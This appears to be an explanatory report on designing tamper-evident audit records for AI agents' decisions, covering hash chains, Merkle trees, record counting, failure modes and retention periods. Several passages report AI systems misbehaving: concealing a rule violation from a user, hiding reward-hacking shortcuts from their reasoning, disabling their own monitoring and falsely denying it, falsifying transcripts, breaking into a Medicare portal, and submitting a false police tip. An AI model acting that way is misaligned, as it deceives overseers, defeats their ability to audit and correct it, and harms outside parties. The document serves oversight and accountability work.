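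OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* shows how much the model version can matter. It compares six models on applying several written safety policies, and their accuracy ranged from 32.1% to 52.2%. Given that gap of about 20 percentage points, the best and worst models must have given different answers in at least a fifth of the cases. Even closely related models differed. The model gpt-oss-20b scored 32.1%, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which OpenAI had trained further for this kind of task, scored 43.6%. A record that named the model only as "gpt-oss" could refer to any of four of the six models.

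When the check is itself a language model, the input includes the whole prompt, with the policy text and any examples in it. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt may produce "allow" on one run and "block" on the next. The record should therefore include the settings that control this randomness, and an auditor should rerun the check many times. If the check blocks a draft in 97 of 100 reruns, a recorded "allow" was probably a fluke. If it blocks the draft in 55, the policy's wording may not settle the case. Providers retire old models, though, and after that nobody can rerun the check, so the original score and output are the only evidence left.

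If the system stores exact inputs, the record of an email blocked under rule 7 would contain the account number that the rule protects. Tallam allows the system to remove such details before it seals the record. A company could also store a cryptographic fingerprint of the input, a short code for checking whether a copy found elsewhere matches the original. But nobody can replay the classifier's decision from a fingerprint, or from a text with the decisive digits removed. A company that needs replay has to keep the full text somewhere, under tighter access than the rest of the record.

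### The agent's written reasoning as evidence

The reason field is for the check's reason for its verdict. Many agents also produce reasoning text before they act, but that text concerns why the agent proposed the action, so it needs a separate field that is clearly labeled as the agent's reasoning.

An agent's reasoning text is well worth keeping. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent from an official tutorial by Google and the data-science site Kaggle, running on Google's Gemini 3 model. After a tool returned an unexpected response, the agent stated in its reasoning text the rule that applied and that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway and concealed this in its message to the user. It also discussed the concealment in its reasoning text. An investigator with only the final message would have had no reason to look further.

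Reasoning that mentions a violation is therefore a strong lead, but a model can also commit a violation without mentioning it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well on a task without doing it as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

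Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training, while words about shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning. An auditor who searched the reasoning for those words would have reported a great improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run that produced these percentages was small and contributed to no production model, so they may not carry over to other systems. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

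Suppose, for illustration, that one solution in ten contains a shortcut and that the reasoning never mentions a shortcut that isn't there. If the reasoning fails to mention 11.2% of shortcuts, about 1.2% of the solutions whose reasoning mentions no shortcut still contain one. If it fails to mention 36.4%, about 3.9% do. Clean reasoning still lowers the probability from one in ten in the second case, but by less, and an investigator can't tell from a single transcript which case applies.

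Leaving an agent's reasoning ungraded during training may not be enough to protect it. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) considers an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still increases the average reward, training can favour motivated reasoning, which is reasoning bent towards a convenient conclusion, even when the reward never evaluates the reasoning directly. This is an analysis of incentives, not an experiment. If it is right, an investigator may face a text that discusses the rule at length and plausibly explains why it didn't apply. Such a text is harder to deal with than one that never mentions the rule, because the explanation can be mistaken for a sound reason.

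Newer models may also do more of their reasoning outside the text they write. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it operate outside the step-by-step reasoning most such models use. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, the technique can make the written reasoning a less faithful guide to what the model does, although nobody has yet observed this problem with Astra in practice. If it does occur, a company that stores all the written reasoning could still lack a record of part of the model's reasoning.

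An auditor can judge compliance more reliably from the arguments, results and approvals than from the agent's reasoning, which is better used to work out where to look. Some monitors read the reasoning before reaching a verdict, and replaying those checks requires a record of it, whether or not it is faithful.

### One record or several logs

A single tool call usually passes through several layers of a system, so the nine fields may end up scattered among them. Tallam's five-plane architecture gathers them into one evidence record per decision. The reasoning plane makes the decision and opens a provisional record with the chain of requests, the verdict, the policy clauses behind it and a set of identifiers. It then sends instructions to the network, identity, endpoint and data planes. Each carries out its part and returns a small signed statement of whether it succeeded. The audit component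 adds the statements to the record and seals it.

Tallam describes an agent that retrieves a quarterly report for an employee. The finished record shows that the system allowed the action to continue at four points, narrowed the agent's permissions at another, and changed the arguments at one more so that personal details came back as placeholders. It also shows that the data plane substituted the placeholders, the identity plane issued reduced credentials, and the network and endpoint planes carried out their assigned tasks.

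With separate logs, the login system would record a new credential for the same retrieval, the database would record a query, and the firewall would record a connection. All three entries could be accurate without showing that the credential was limited because a rule forbids sending finance data outside after reading it. Someone would have to match the entries by user and time, which works for an employee who opens one document but works poorly for an agent that makes a dozen calls in the same second on machines whose clocks are out of sync.

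Separate logs have an advantage that Tallam's account underplays. If a call bypasses the reasoning plane, nobody opens a provisional record, so the other planes have nothing to annotate. A firewall that independently logs every connection would still record the outbound connection. The signed statements preserve part of this independence, since an auditor who has only the data plane's statements can verify what that plane did and work out which other records should exist. But these statements are about instructions, so they don't cover a call that bypassed the reasoning plane and came with no instruction.

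The single record also takes time to complete. A network rule takes effect in less than a millisecond, while a detailed check on data may take seconds. For low-stakes actions, Tallam lets the call proceed before every plane has reported and undoes it if one fails, so the record can't be final when the action happens. The departments that run the planes would also have to accept instructions from a central component and report back to it, which many companies will find harder than the programming. Tallam has built and tested the core of the policy engine, but not the full system with live agents, so any practical advantage over separate logs has not yet been measured.

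A company can get much of the benefit with much less effort by giving every tool call an identifier and passing it through every layer. Tallam's identifiers follow the conventions of distributed tracing, a widespread method for tracking one request through many programs, and the evidence records can go into the company's existing log store. A shared identifier makes it reliable to match records across layers, but the reason for a decision will still be missing if no layer records it, so at least one check has to store the rule and the grounds for the verdict.

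### Who is responsible for which fields

The provider and the deployer may each assume that the other is keeping the record. International guidance from a May 2026 meeting of AI safety researchers, companies and government institutes in Singapore divides the work. An agent's developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and reasoning traces, including how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs, and connect them to alerts. When several agents work together, whoever operates the coordinating layer is responsible for keeping the trail coherent across agents and organisations.

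Under the guidance, developers should also build an interface that shows users what the agent did on their behalf. In the bookkeeper case, the employee whose name was on the email could have opened this interface that afternoon and found a message that someone else had approved, a day before the complaint arrived.

The request for rejected plans goes further than most of the designs discussed here. A rejected plan never becomes a tool call, so it never reaches an enforcement check. The only source for it is the agent's own text, which has the limits that the Google run exposed. The guidance is less detailed about the checks themselves. Its list of things to capture covers the agent from input to outcome but omits the verdict, the version of the rule and the name of the approver, although a separate principle on human oversight describes approvals as explicit, recorded decisions. A developer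 could log everything on the list and still leave rule 9 undecidable. Deployers who rely on the guidance should add those three fields to their specification before the agent goes into use, because Proposition 1 applies to every run without them.

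## Making sure every decision is recorded and stays unaltered

A decision record with all nine fields helps an investigator only if it exists and nobody has changed it. In the bookkeeper's case, the account manager who approved the second draft might gain from a small edit to the log. An entry may also be missing because the recorder, the component that writes the entries, was down. Cryptography is good at exposing edits but does very little about missing entries. A company has to find those by counting, and prevent them by deciding what the agent may do while the recorder is down.

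### Protecting the entries that exist

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, anyone who can write to the database can change an entry undetected. Level 1 is append-only storage, which allows new entries but prevents old ones from being deleted or reordered. Some databases offer this as a setting, so the log is only as secure as the company keeps the account that can switch the setting off.

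At level 2, the entries form a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, called a hash, that changes completely if a single character of the text changes. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two texts with the same hash. The recorder computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the hash of the entry before it:

hash 1 = H(start value, entry 1)
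hash 2 = H(hash 1, entry 2)
hash 3 = H(hash 2, entry 3)

For the bookkeeper's email, the chain might look like this. The codes are invented, and a real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, draft 1, block, rule 7 | start | 9c4e |
| 2 | 14:03, draft 2, escalate, rule 9 | 9c4e | 27b1 |
| 3 | 14:09, draft 2, allow, account manager | 27b1 | e05d |

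The manager might change "escalate" in entry 2 to "allow" to make the approval look like a formality, as if rule 9 had already let the email through. An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 2 would then get, say, 83fa instead of the stored 27b1. The manager can store 83fa too, but entry 3 still contains 27b1 as its previous hash, so the two entries don't match. If the manager corrects entry 3, its own hash changes from e05d to, say, 61c8. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who noted e05d beforehand can show that the log has changed.

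With the chain, somebody still has to protect the log's latest hash, but no longer the whole log. The end of the log is the weak point, because if the manager deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still fit together and the log stops at 14:03. Shaw (2026) points out in *No Decision Without a Record* that a chain also passes verification after losing its newest entries in a crash.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a recent design built on a hash chain. Its open-source library writes one line per event to a file and links the lines with SHA-256, starting from the fixed word "GENESIS". A verifier recomputes the chain and reports how many events it checked and where the first mismatch is. Human decisions go into the same chain as technical events. Anyone who approves a deployment or waives a control enters their name,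 reasons and the scope of the decision, and changing those reasons later breaks the chain.

Recomputing the hash chain can confirm that nobody has altered the entries in a record, but a file that has lost its last hundred lines also passes unless the auditor knows what the last hash should be. Ojewale and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the check also rules out truncation. Their design was made for a model's life cycle, from training to monitoring, and would need additions for an agent's tool calls. For example, its list of events includes one for a triggered guardrail but none for a guardrail that let a request through.

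Level 3 adds digital signatures. The recorder signs each entry or batch with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The manager can recompute hashes but can't sign the altered entries, so the signature check fails at entry 2. An administrator with access to the secret key can still sign a false history, which is a reason to keep the key in separate hardware.

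Nian and colleagues describe level 3 as allowing a third party to verify the record without relying on the original system. That is true of edits by people who don't have the key, but a company that holds its own key can rewrite its log and sign it again, and the third party will still find valid signatures throughout. Nian and colleagues also note that a signature covers only the period after signing, so one added to an old log on Friday can't show that nobody changed the entries on Thursday.

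A copy held by an outside party closes this gap, although the scale has no level for it. The company only has to hand over the latest hash, not the log itself. If an outsider received e05d at 14:10, a log whose third entry ends in 61c8 can't be the original. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that the company operating the agent issue the records and an independent "evidence custodian" run the log. This fails if the two collude. A dishonest custodian could also show different versions of the log to different people, which is a reason to use more than one custodian.

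The company also has to choose how often to send the hash, because it can still rewrite any entry added since it last sent one. If its agents make 10,000 calls a day, sending the hash daily leaves up to 10,000 entries open to rewriting. Sending it hourly leaves about 417, and sending it every five minutes leaves about 35. Shaw tested a system that periodically signs a summary of its log, and up to several hundred entries at a time were not yet covered by a signature.

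### One entry among a million

A hash chain is slow to check. To confirm that the manager's approval belongs to a log of a million entries, an auditor has to recompute every hash from that entry to the end. To do this, the auditor needs the text of all those entries, including emails about other customers.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The recorder hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. In a log of eight entries, the recorder pairs entry 3 with entry 4, then that pair with entries 1–2, then those four with entries 5–8. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company supplies its text and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for the pair 1–2 and one for the group 5–8. The auditor hashes the text, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, hashing at each step, and compares the final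 hash with the root.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so 20 hashes are enough to prove that a log of about a million entries (2^20 is 1,048,576) contains a particular entry. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes, and it doesn't disclose the text of any other entry.

Shaw credits a 2009 design by Crosby and Wallach, the history tree, with short proofs of this kind. The history tree also allows proofs that entries have only been added to a log. An auditor who kept Monday's root can check that Friday's log still begins with Monday's entries, without rereading them. As with the chain, the auditor has to get the root from someone other than the company being audited, because the company could rewrite its log and compute a new root in moments.

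### Finding entries that nobody wrote

None of these methods can detect an entry that the recorder never wrote. If the recorder skips 7 of 1,000 decisions, the chain of 993 entries is still consistent. A Merkle tree can prove that an entry is present, but not that a missing one should have been there.

A simple count can. Every call that an agent proposes must end in one of the three verdicts or in an error, so the following must hold:

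proposed calls = allowed + blocked + escalated + errors

Suppose an agent proposed 1,000 calls last week, and the log contains 940 allows, 31 blocks, 18 escalations and four errors. Those add up to 993, so seven records are missing. Each call counts once, under its first verdict, so a manager's later approval of an escalated call doesn't add to the total.

The tools' own logs can help identify the seven calls that have no decision record. Suppose people approved 12 of the 18 escalated calls, and the four errors each stopped a call from running. Then 940 + 12 = 952 calls should have run. If the mail server, the database and the other tools logged 956 calls in total, four calls ran without a decision record, and the tools' logs show their times and often their contents. The other three aren't in those logs because they never ran. They may have been blocked, refused by a person after escalation,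 or stopped by an error.

If the record of an allow decision is missing, the tool's log can often show that the action was allowed, but it can't reveal a missing record of a block, because a blocked action never runs. *Decision Records* (2026), a proposal for an audit standard, says that most current audit systems can't show that a permission went unused, because they produce a record only when an action happens.

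If a block is missing from the log, evidence of it has to come from the side that made the request. The agent's transcript may contain the error message that followed the block, and the software around the agent can keep its own list of requests and answers. Shaw used such a list to look for lost records. Each request had its own identifier, the requesting program stored each answer, and a separate checker compared the answers with the log.

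Comparing identifiers is safer than comparing totals, because a duplicate record can offset a missing one. After a breakdown, Shaw found 65 calls with two records each. The calling software had timed out and recorded that the call ran unchecked, and the check had then recorded a decision as well. If 65 other records had been missing, the totals would still have matched.

The count of 1,000 must also come from somewhere other than the check. If the check crashes before it counts a call, that call is missing from both totals, so they still match. The natural place to count is in the software that receives the model's output, before it passes anything on.

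### Proposed standards for recording refusals

Several people have proposed formats for such records at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. The drafts described here are individual submissions, which anyone may make, and the IETF has not endorsed them. Some concern auditing in general, such as *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), which proposes linking what a user intended, what the user delegated, what the agent was authorised to do and what it did. According to Shaw, IETF participants are discussing agent auditing but have not yet formed a working group for it.

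*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) covers the recording of refusals. SCITT is an IETF architecture in which a company sends signed statements to an append-only log and gets back a receipt proving that the statement is in the log. Kamimura requires an AI system to record an "attempt" before any safety evaluation begins, and later to record exactly one outcome (denied, generated or error). This builds in the counting test, since an attempt without an outcome shows that a record is missing or the request is still in progress.

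The proposal covers requests to generate content, such as images, and would need changes for tool calls. It has no outcome for escalation, so an email awaiting a manager's decision would look the same as one whose record had been lost. It also requires the log to keep only a hash of each prompt, so that the log doesn't become a collection of harmful material. This is sensible for abusive images, but an auditor who has only the log can confirm that a refusal took place, not whether it was right.

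Kamimura acknowledges that the count can't detect an attempt the system never logged. It also can't detect the removal of an attempt together with its outcome, because the totals still match. An outside party can detect that removal if it holds a commitment to the whole set of entries, such as a Merkle root with the number of entries. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation, and no regulator, court or auditor has yet accepted a package of these records as evidence.

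In *Refusal Transparency*, Sabey (2026) objects that vendors assert their systems' refusals without providing evidence, and proposes a signed report of a test attack on a live system. For each attempt, the report gives the system's stated reason for refusing and the events that would have been logged if the attack had succeeded. It also includes the complete signed log, which does not contain those events. This is stronger evidence than a vendor's word, but it covers only attacks that a tester chose, so it would not cover the bookkeeper's email, which was ordinary work.

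*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a hash-chained format for agent logs in general, with optional signatures. Shaw reports that the latest version requires a record before any denied or high-risk action, along with signed statements that the log is complete. If such a statement is false, an auditor can hold the signer responsible, but the statement doesn't prove that the log is complete. Shaw cites another IETF draft, which acknowledges that no check of the records can establish whether every relevant action produced one.

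### Keeping the agent away from its own record

All of this assumes that the recorder is honest, which is a poor assumption if the agent does the recording. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported OpenAI's disclosure that agents had weakened its safety monitoring and that one of them had falsely denied it. An investigator with only that agent's account would have concluded that the monitoring was intact. Agents can also leave more detailed false evidence, such as the falsified entries in the transcripts of an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

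An agent that can edit its log may do so without meaning to deceive, for example because an instruction to tidy up a folder seemed to include the log. Whatever the agent's intent, the check should write the decision record to storage that the agent can't change, using an account that the agent can't use.

The agent must also have no access to anything that controls the recording, such as the signing key, the address of the log server and the setting that turns logging off. For instance, the settings file that can turn off Claude Code's log export sits in a code repository, where coding agents routinely edit files. Nian and colleagues found an add-on for OpenClaw that instructed the agent to modify a memory file that influences its behaviour in later sessions. An agent with that kind of access to its own machine can probably also reach a log file stored there.

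Oathpost, the checking service that Shaw built and tested, still has a weak point of this sort. When the service doesn't answer and the settings let the call run anyway, a client library inside the agent's application writes a "gap marker" noting that the call ran without a decision. The library stores the marker in a file on the application's side and delivers it later. Until then, the evidence about unchecked calls, which matter most to an investigator, is stored where the agent is most likely to be able to reach it. Shaw assumes that the client is honest and did not test what happens to these markers if the client crashes.

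### When the recorder breaks

Even a recorder that never falsifies entries sometimes fails, and what is lost depends on whether the verdict or the record comes first. If the check gives its verdict before writing the record, a crash in between leaves an email in the bookkeeper's inbox and no entry in the log. If it writes the record first, the worst result is an entry for an email that was never sent.

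Writing the record first is slower, so many systems buffer their entries, collecting them in memory and storing them in batches. A crash destroys whatever is in the buffer. Shaw cites Open Policy Agent, an open-source program for evaluating rules, which buffers its decision logs and drops the oldest entries when the buffer is full. The builders of a gateway for language models reported that their first background queue for audit records silently lost data in production.

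Oathpost writes each decision to a hash chain in a database, waits for confirmation that the entry is on disk, and only then answers. If it can't write the entry, it returns an error instead of the decision. Shaw tested it under 13 kinds of failure, including a crashed database, a cut network connection, full storage and the service itself stopping suddenly. Over 70 runs, five of them without a fault, the test programs sent 155,946 requests. Every decision a client received was in the log exactly once.

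A result of zero losses could also mean that the test could not detect them. Shaw therefore changed one ordinary performance setting so that the database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk, then crashed it five times. Seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared from the record, at least one in each run. All five hash chains still passed verification, so someone who checked only the hashes would not have noticed the losses.

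The evidence for the strict design is good but narrow. Shaw built both the system and the checker, ran everything on one laptop, repeated each breakdown five times and did not test a power cut. Because the system logs each decision before answering, the log also contained decisions for 287 requests that never got an answer. Another 4,548 answers arrived after the client library's two-second timeout. The calls behind these entries may never have run, which is another reason to record the outcome separately from the verdict.

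While the recorder is down, a system can fail closed and refuse calls, or fail open and let them run unrecorded. Suppose the recorder is available 99.9% of the time and a company's agents make 10,000 calls a day. On average, ten calls a day will come during an outage. If the check also needs a rule engine and a cache, each with the same availability and failing independently, about 30 calls a day will be affected.

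An availability of 99.9% allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year, which could come in a single outage affecting about 3,650 calls. Failing closed could then stop business for a working day. Failing open would let all of those calls run without a record, and an attacker who knew this could crash the recorder before doing anything else. If the system failed closed, an attacker could crash the recorder to stop the company's agents, but the company would at least notice.

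A safety check should allow an action only once the record of that decision is safely stored, but it should block an action immediately, even if the recorder isn't working. An action allowed without a record may cause harm that nobody can trace to a rule or a person, whereas a block may prevent harm even if it goes unrecorded.

Failing open can violate this principle in a way that is easy to miss. When Oathpost's rules deny a call but the service can't store the decision, it returns an error without a verdict. A client set to fail open treats the error like any other outage and runs the denied call. This follows from the design as Shaw describes it, though the tests included no enforced denials. Failing open is Oathpost's default, and Shaw advises changing it for every agent whose rules are meant to be binding.

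Unrecorded blocks still matter because they hide retries and lead reviewers to undercount how often the filter stops harmless mail. But if a company can delay only some calls until their records are safely stored, it should start with the allowed calls that could do the most damage.

The choice can also differ from tool to tool. Shaw describes Tracekit, a system that refuses calls to some types of tool while its signing component is unreachable. It lets other types run and records the gap later. Tallam generally requires systems to fail closed, so an action goes ahead only if every part of the system confirms that it has done its share, but relaxes this for low-stakes actions. The company in the example could reasonably stop outside mail and payments during an outage while letting the agent keep reading the calendar.

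### What recording costs

Nian and colleagues answer the usual objection, that these measures slow the agent down, with figures from Aegis, which stores each verdict in a signed hash chain. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It delayed 95% of calls by no more than 14.7 milliseconds and 99% by no more than 23.1. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to produce its next step, so the median delay adds less than 1% even to a one-second step.

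In the same evaluation, Aegis blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls. At that rate, a company with 10,000 harmless calls a day would have about 120 false alarms, twelve times the number of calls that would arrive during a recorder outage. A company that can tolerate the false alarms can probably also tolerate failing closed, provided its outages are short.

Aegis shares two of its three authors with the position paper that cites these results, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools. They break the 8.3 milliseconds down into content extraction, a network round trip, classification and rule evaluation. They don't list writing the record to disk, so the figure may not include the wait that Oathpost imposes before every answer.

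Other measurements suggest that hashing takes almost no time and that most of the delay comes from storing the entry safely. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds its checks into an operating system, reports that adding a decision to a hash chain takes 0.73 microseconds. In Shaw's tests, forcing one line of text onto a local disk took about 90 microseconds, so the 0.73 microseconds is very unlikely to include that step. Shaw also cites a prototype by Beshane that handled 27,193 requests a second when it buffered records, but only about 242 when it waited for each record to reach the disk.

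Oathpost took a median of 28 milliseconds per decision at low load, and writing the record accounted for about 45% of the server's time. Most of the writing time went to preparing the entry and exchanging messages with the database. With waiting for the disk turned off, the average write still took 10.5 milliseconds, down from 12.9. A recorder far from its database would therefore be much slower, because each entry needs several of these exchanges and entries are written one at a time.

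Shaw found that one customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second before delays became noticeable, though results ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 across repetitions. Even the lowest rate amounts to almost 1.7 million decisions a day. A company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would come near the limit only if many calls arrived within the same few seconds.

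## How long to keep the record and who may read it

Most systems delete their records on a schedule. If an incident comes to light before the scheduled date, the company can suspend deletion and keep the evidence, but after that date the record is gone, however complete or well protected it was. Choosing a retention period therefore means estimating how long incidents take to discover.

A record helps only if it is kept for longer than it takes to discover the action. In the bookkeeper's case, discovery took one day, so almost any retention period would do. But a company might have 20 incidents, of which eight are discovered within a week, five more within 30 days, four more within 90 days and the last three within a year. Keeping records for 30 days would preserve the evidence for 13 of the 20 (65%), and keeping them for 90 days would preserve it for 17 (85%).

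No company knows these numbers in advance, and its own history is a poor guide. Some incidents come to light only because someone searches old records. A company that deletes everything after 30 days will never find those incidents, and may conclude from the ones it knows about that 30 days is enough.

The delay is also longer for outsiders. The company that holds the record can suspend deletion as soon as it notices a problem, but the people affected can't ask for that until someone tells them about it.

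### What providers keep by default

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* still gave both figures for business customers, including those who reach the model through its API, the interface for other programs. By December, Anthropic's *API and data retention* stated that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. The two pages are compatible if 30 days is an upper limit. An investigator should read it that way and not count on Anthropic still having the text, even on the second day.

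| Anthropic's data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| API prompts and outputs, most models | Not by default; 30 days at most |
| The same for "Covered Models" (the Fable and Mythos series) | 30 days |
| Content that safety classifiers have flagged | Up to 2 years |
| Classifier scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
| Transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on users' machines, for the Compliance API | 6 years, unless the customer sets another period |
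| API prompts and outputs under zero data retention | Not after the response, unless flagged or required by law |

If the classifier flags an attack, the text may be kept for two years, but if it misses the attack, the text is deleted within 30 days, even though an investigator would need it to see where the check failed. A score may be kept for several years after the flagged text is deleted, but by then an investigator can't rerun the classifier on that text to check the score.

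Zero data retention is an agreement under which the provider stores no prompts or outputs after returning a response. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under such agreements, so a verdict may remain after the input it was based on is gone. Customers can also trigger exceptions to the agreement by accident. Batch jobs stay on Anthropic's servers for 29 days, data from its code-running tool for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or someone deletes them. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block these features.

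OpenAI similarly keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, unless the law requires longer, according to company documentation quoted by PhyseaWiki, a reference site on AI. The logs exclude content from customers whom OpenAI has approved for zero retention.

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for Covered Models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through, as with the blocked draft and its rewording but on a larger scale.

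### Two incidents against a 30-day limit

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic notified them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

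The notice reached the police 81 days after the tip. Under a 30-day limit, the transcript would have been deleted by 17 August, 51 days before the notice, unless Anthropic had already noticed the incident and suspended deletion. The site's own record survived, and the police could confirm from their records that a tip had arrived and that nobody had acted on it. But connecting the tip to a model and to the task the model was performing required Anthropic's transcript. Without it, the tip would still have looked like spam.

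The Australian case is better documented because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending and tried, but failed, to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

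OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

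A 30-day limit would have erased the run by 19 July, 24 days before the latest date OpenAI could have documented it. The loss would have been greater than in an ordinary investigation because OpenAI found the breach by searching stored runs. OpenAI also told the agency that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, but that assurance is useful only if the review covered the complete run.

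Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for tests in which Claude had reached real systems by mistake. The search found three incidents and missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026. Staff came across that set only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude's review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

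| Incident | Action | Discovery or notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | Police notified 7 October | 81 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | Documented by 12 August; agency notified 10 September | 54 days at most; 83 days |
| Fourth incident in Anthropic's tests | January | August | At least six months |

Keeping records for 90 days would have covered the first two cases with about a week to spare, and a year would have covered all three. Three cases are too few to estimate how delays are distributed, and retrospective searches tend to turn up old incidents. All three also happened in the developers' own runs, to which the limits for customers don't apply. They still show the risk to a customer whose only record of what its agents did is a provider's 30-day copy.

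### Reasons to keep less

The companies that hold these records have good reasons to delete them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. It also forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. Investigating incidents is a legitimate purpose, but a company would struggle to argue that it requires keeping the full text of every calendar look-up for two years.

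A company can keep records of risky actions for longer and delete the rest sooner. If its agents make 10,000 calls a day, keeping everything for two years means holding 7.3 million records. Keeping everything for 30 days and the riskiest 2% for two years means holding 440,000, about 6% as many. Any minimum period set by law takes precedence.

Choosing the 2% is difficult. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was doing web research, which most companies would class as low-risk. Sorting calls by what they do works better than sorting them by task. A rule that keeps any call submitting data to an outside server should have kept the calls to both the portal and the police form. It would also include many harmless searches, so the share kept might be well above 2%.

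Deletion also has to work with the hash chain, because removing the text of one entry makes the chain fail verification. The usual solution is to store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain, so the company can delete an email without changing the chain. But a hash alone may not hide a short text. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, and a computer that tries ten million a second will find the right one within ten seconds. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, provided the company stores that value with the text and deletes both together.

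Confidentiality is the objection that led providers to change their terms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports feedback from more than 100 customers, many in regulated industries. They work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and they wanted anyone who reviewed a flagged conversation to be "one of their own". If another company stored their data, they would also have to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts.

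Anthropic responded with a system that lets customers keep the data in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic and send any warnings to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to read the text. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes this as a retreat after pushback from businesses, and notes that OpenAI had announced a month earlier a system for monitoring without retaining prompts or outputs.

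The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies, so the customer decides when the evidence is deleted. This works well for a bank that wants to investigate its own agents, but less well for anyone those agents harm. A later search like those that uncovered the Medicare breach and the January incident would need the cooperation of a customer who may not want to know what happened.

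Splitting the key is another way to keep a record without letting any one party read it. The company encrypts the text and divides the key among, say, itself, its data protection officer and an outside auditor, so that any two of them can decrypt it together. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 does this with a straight line. Suppose the key is 1234 and the company picks a random slope of 166:

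y = 1234 + 166x

The three parties receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 1400, 1566 and 1732. The company and the auditor hold 1400 and 1732. These differ by 332 over two steps, so the slope is 166. Going back one step from 1400, to x = 0, gives 1234. One point isn't enough, because a line through it can have any slope. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing. The scheme prevents casual reading, but two parties can still collude, and if two of them lose their shares, the record can't be recovered.

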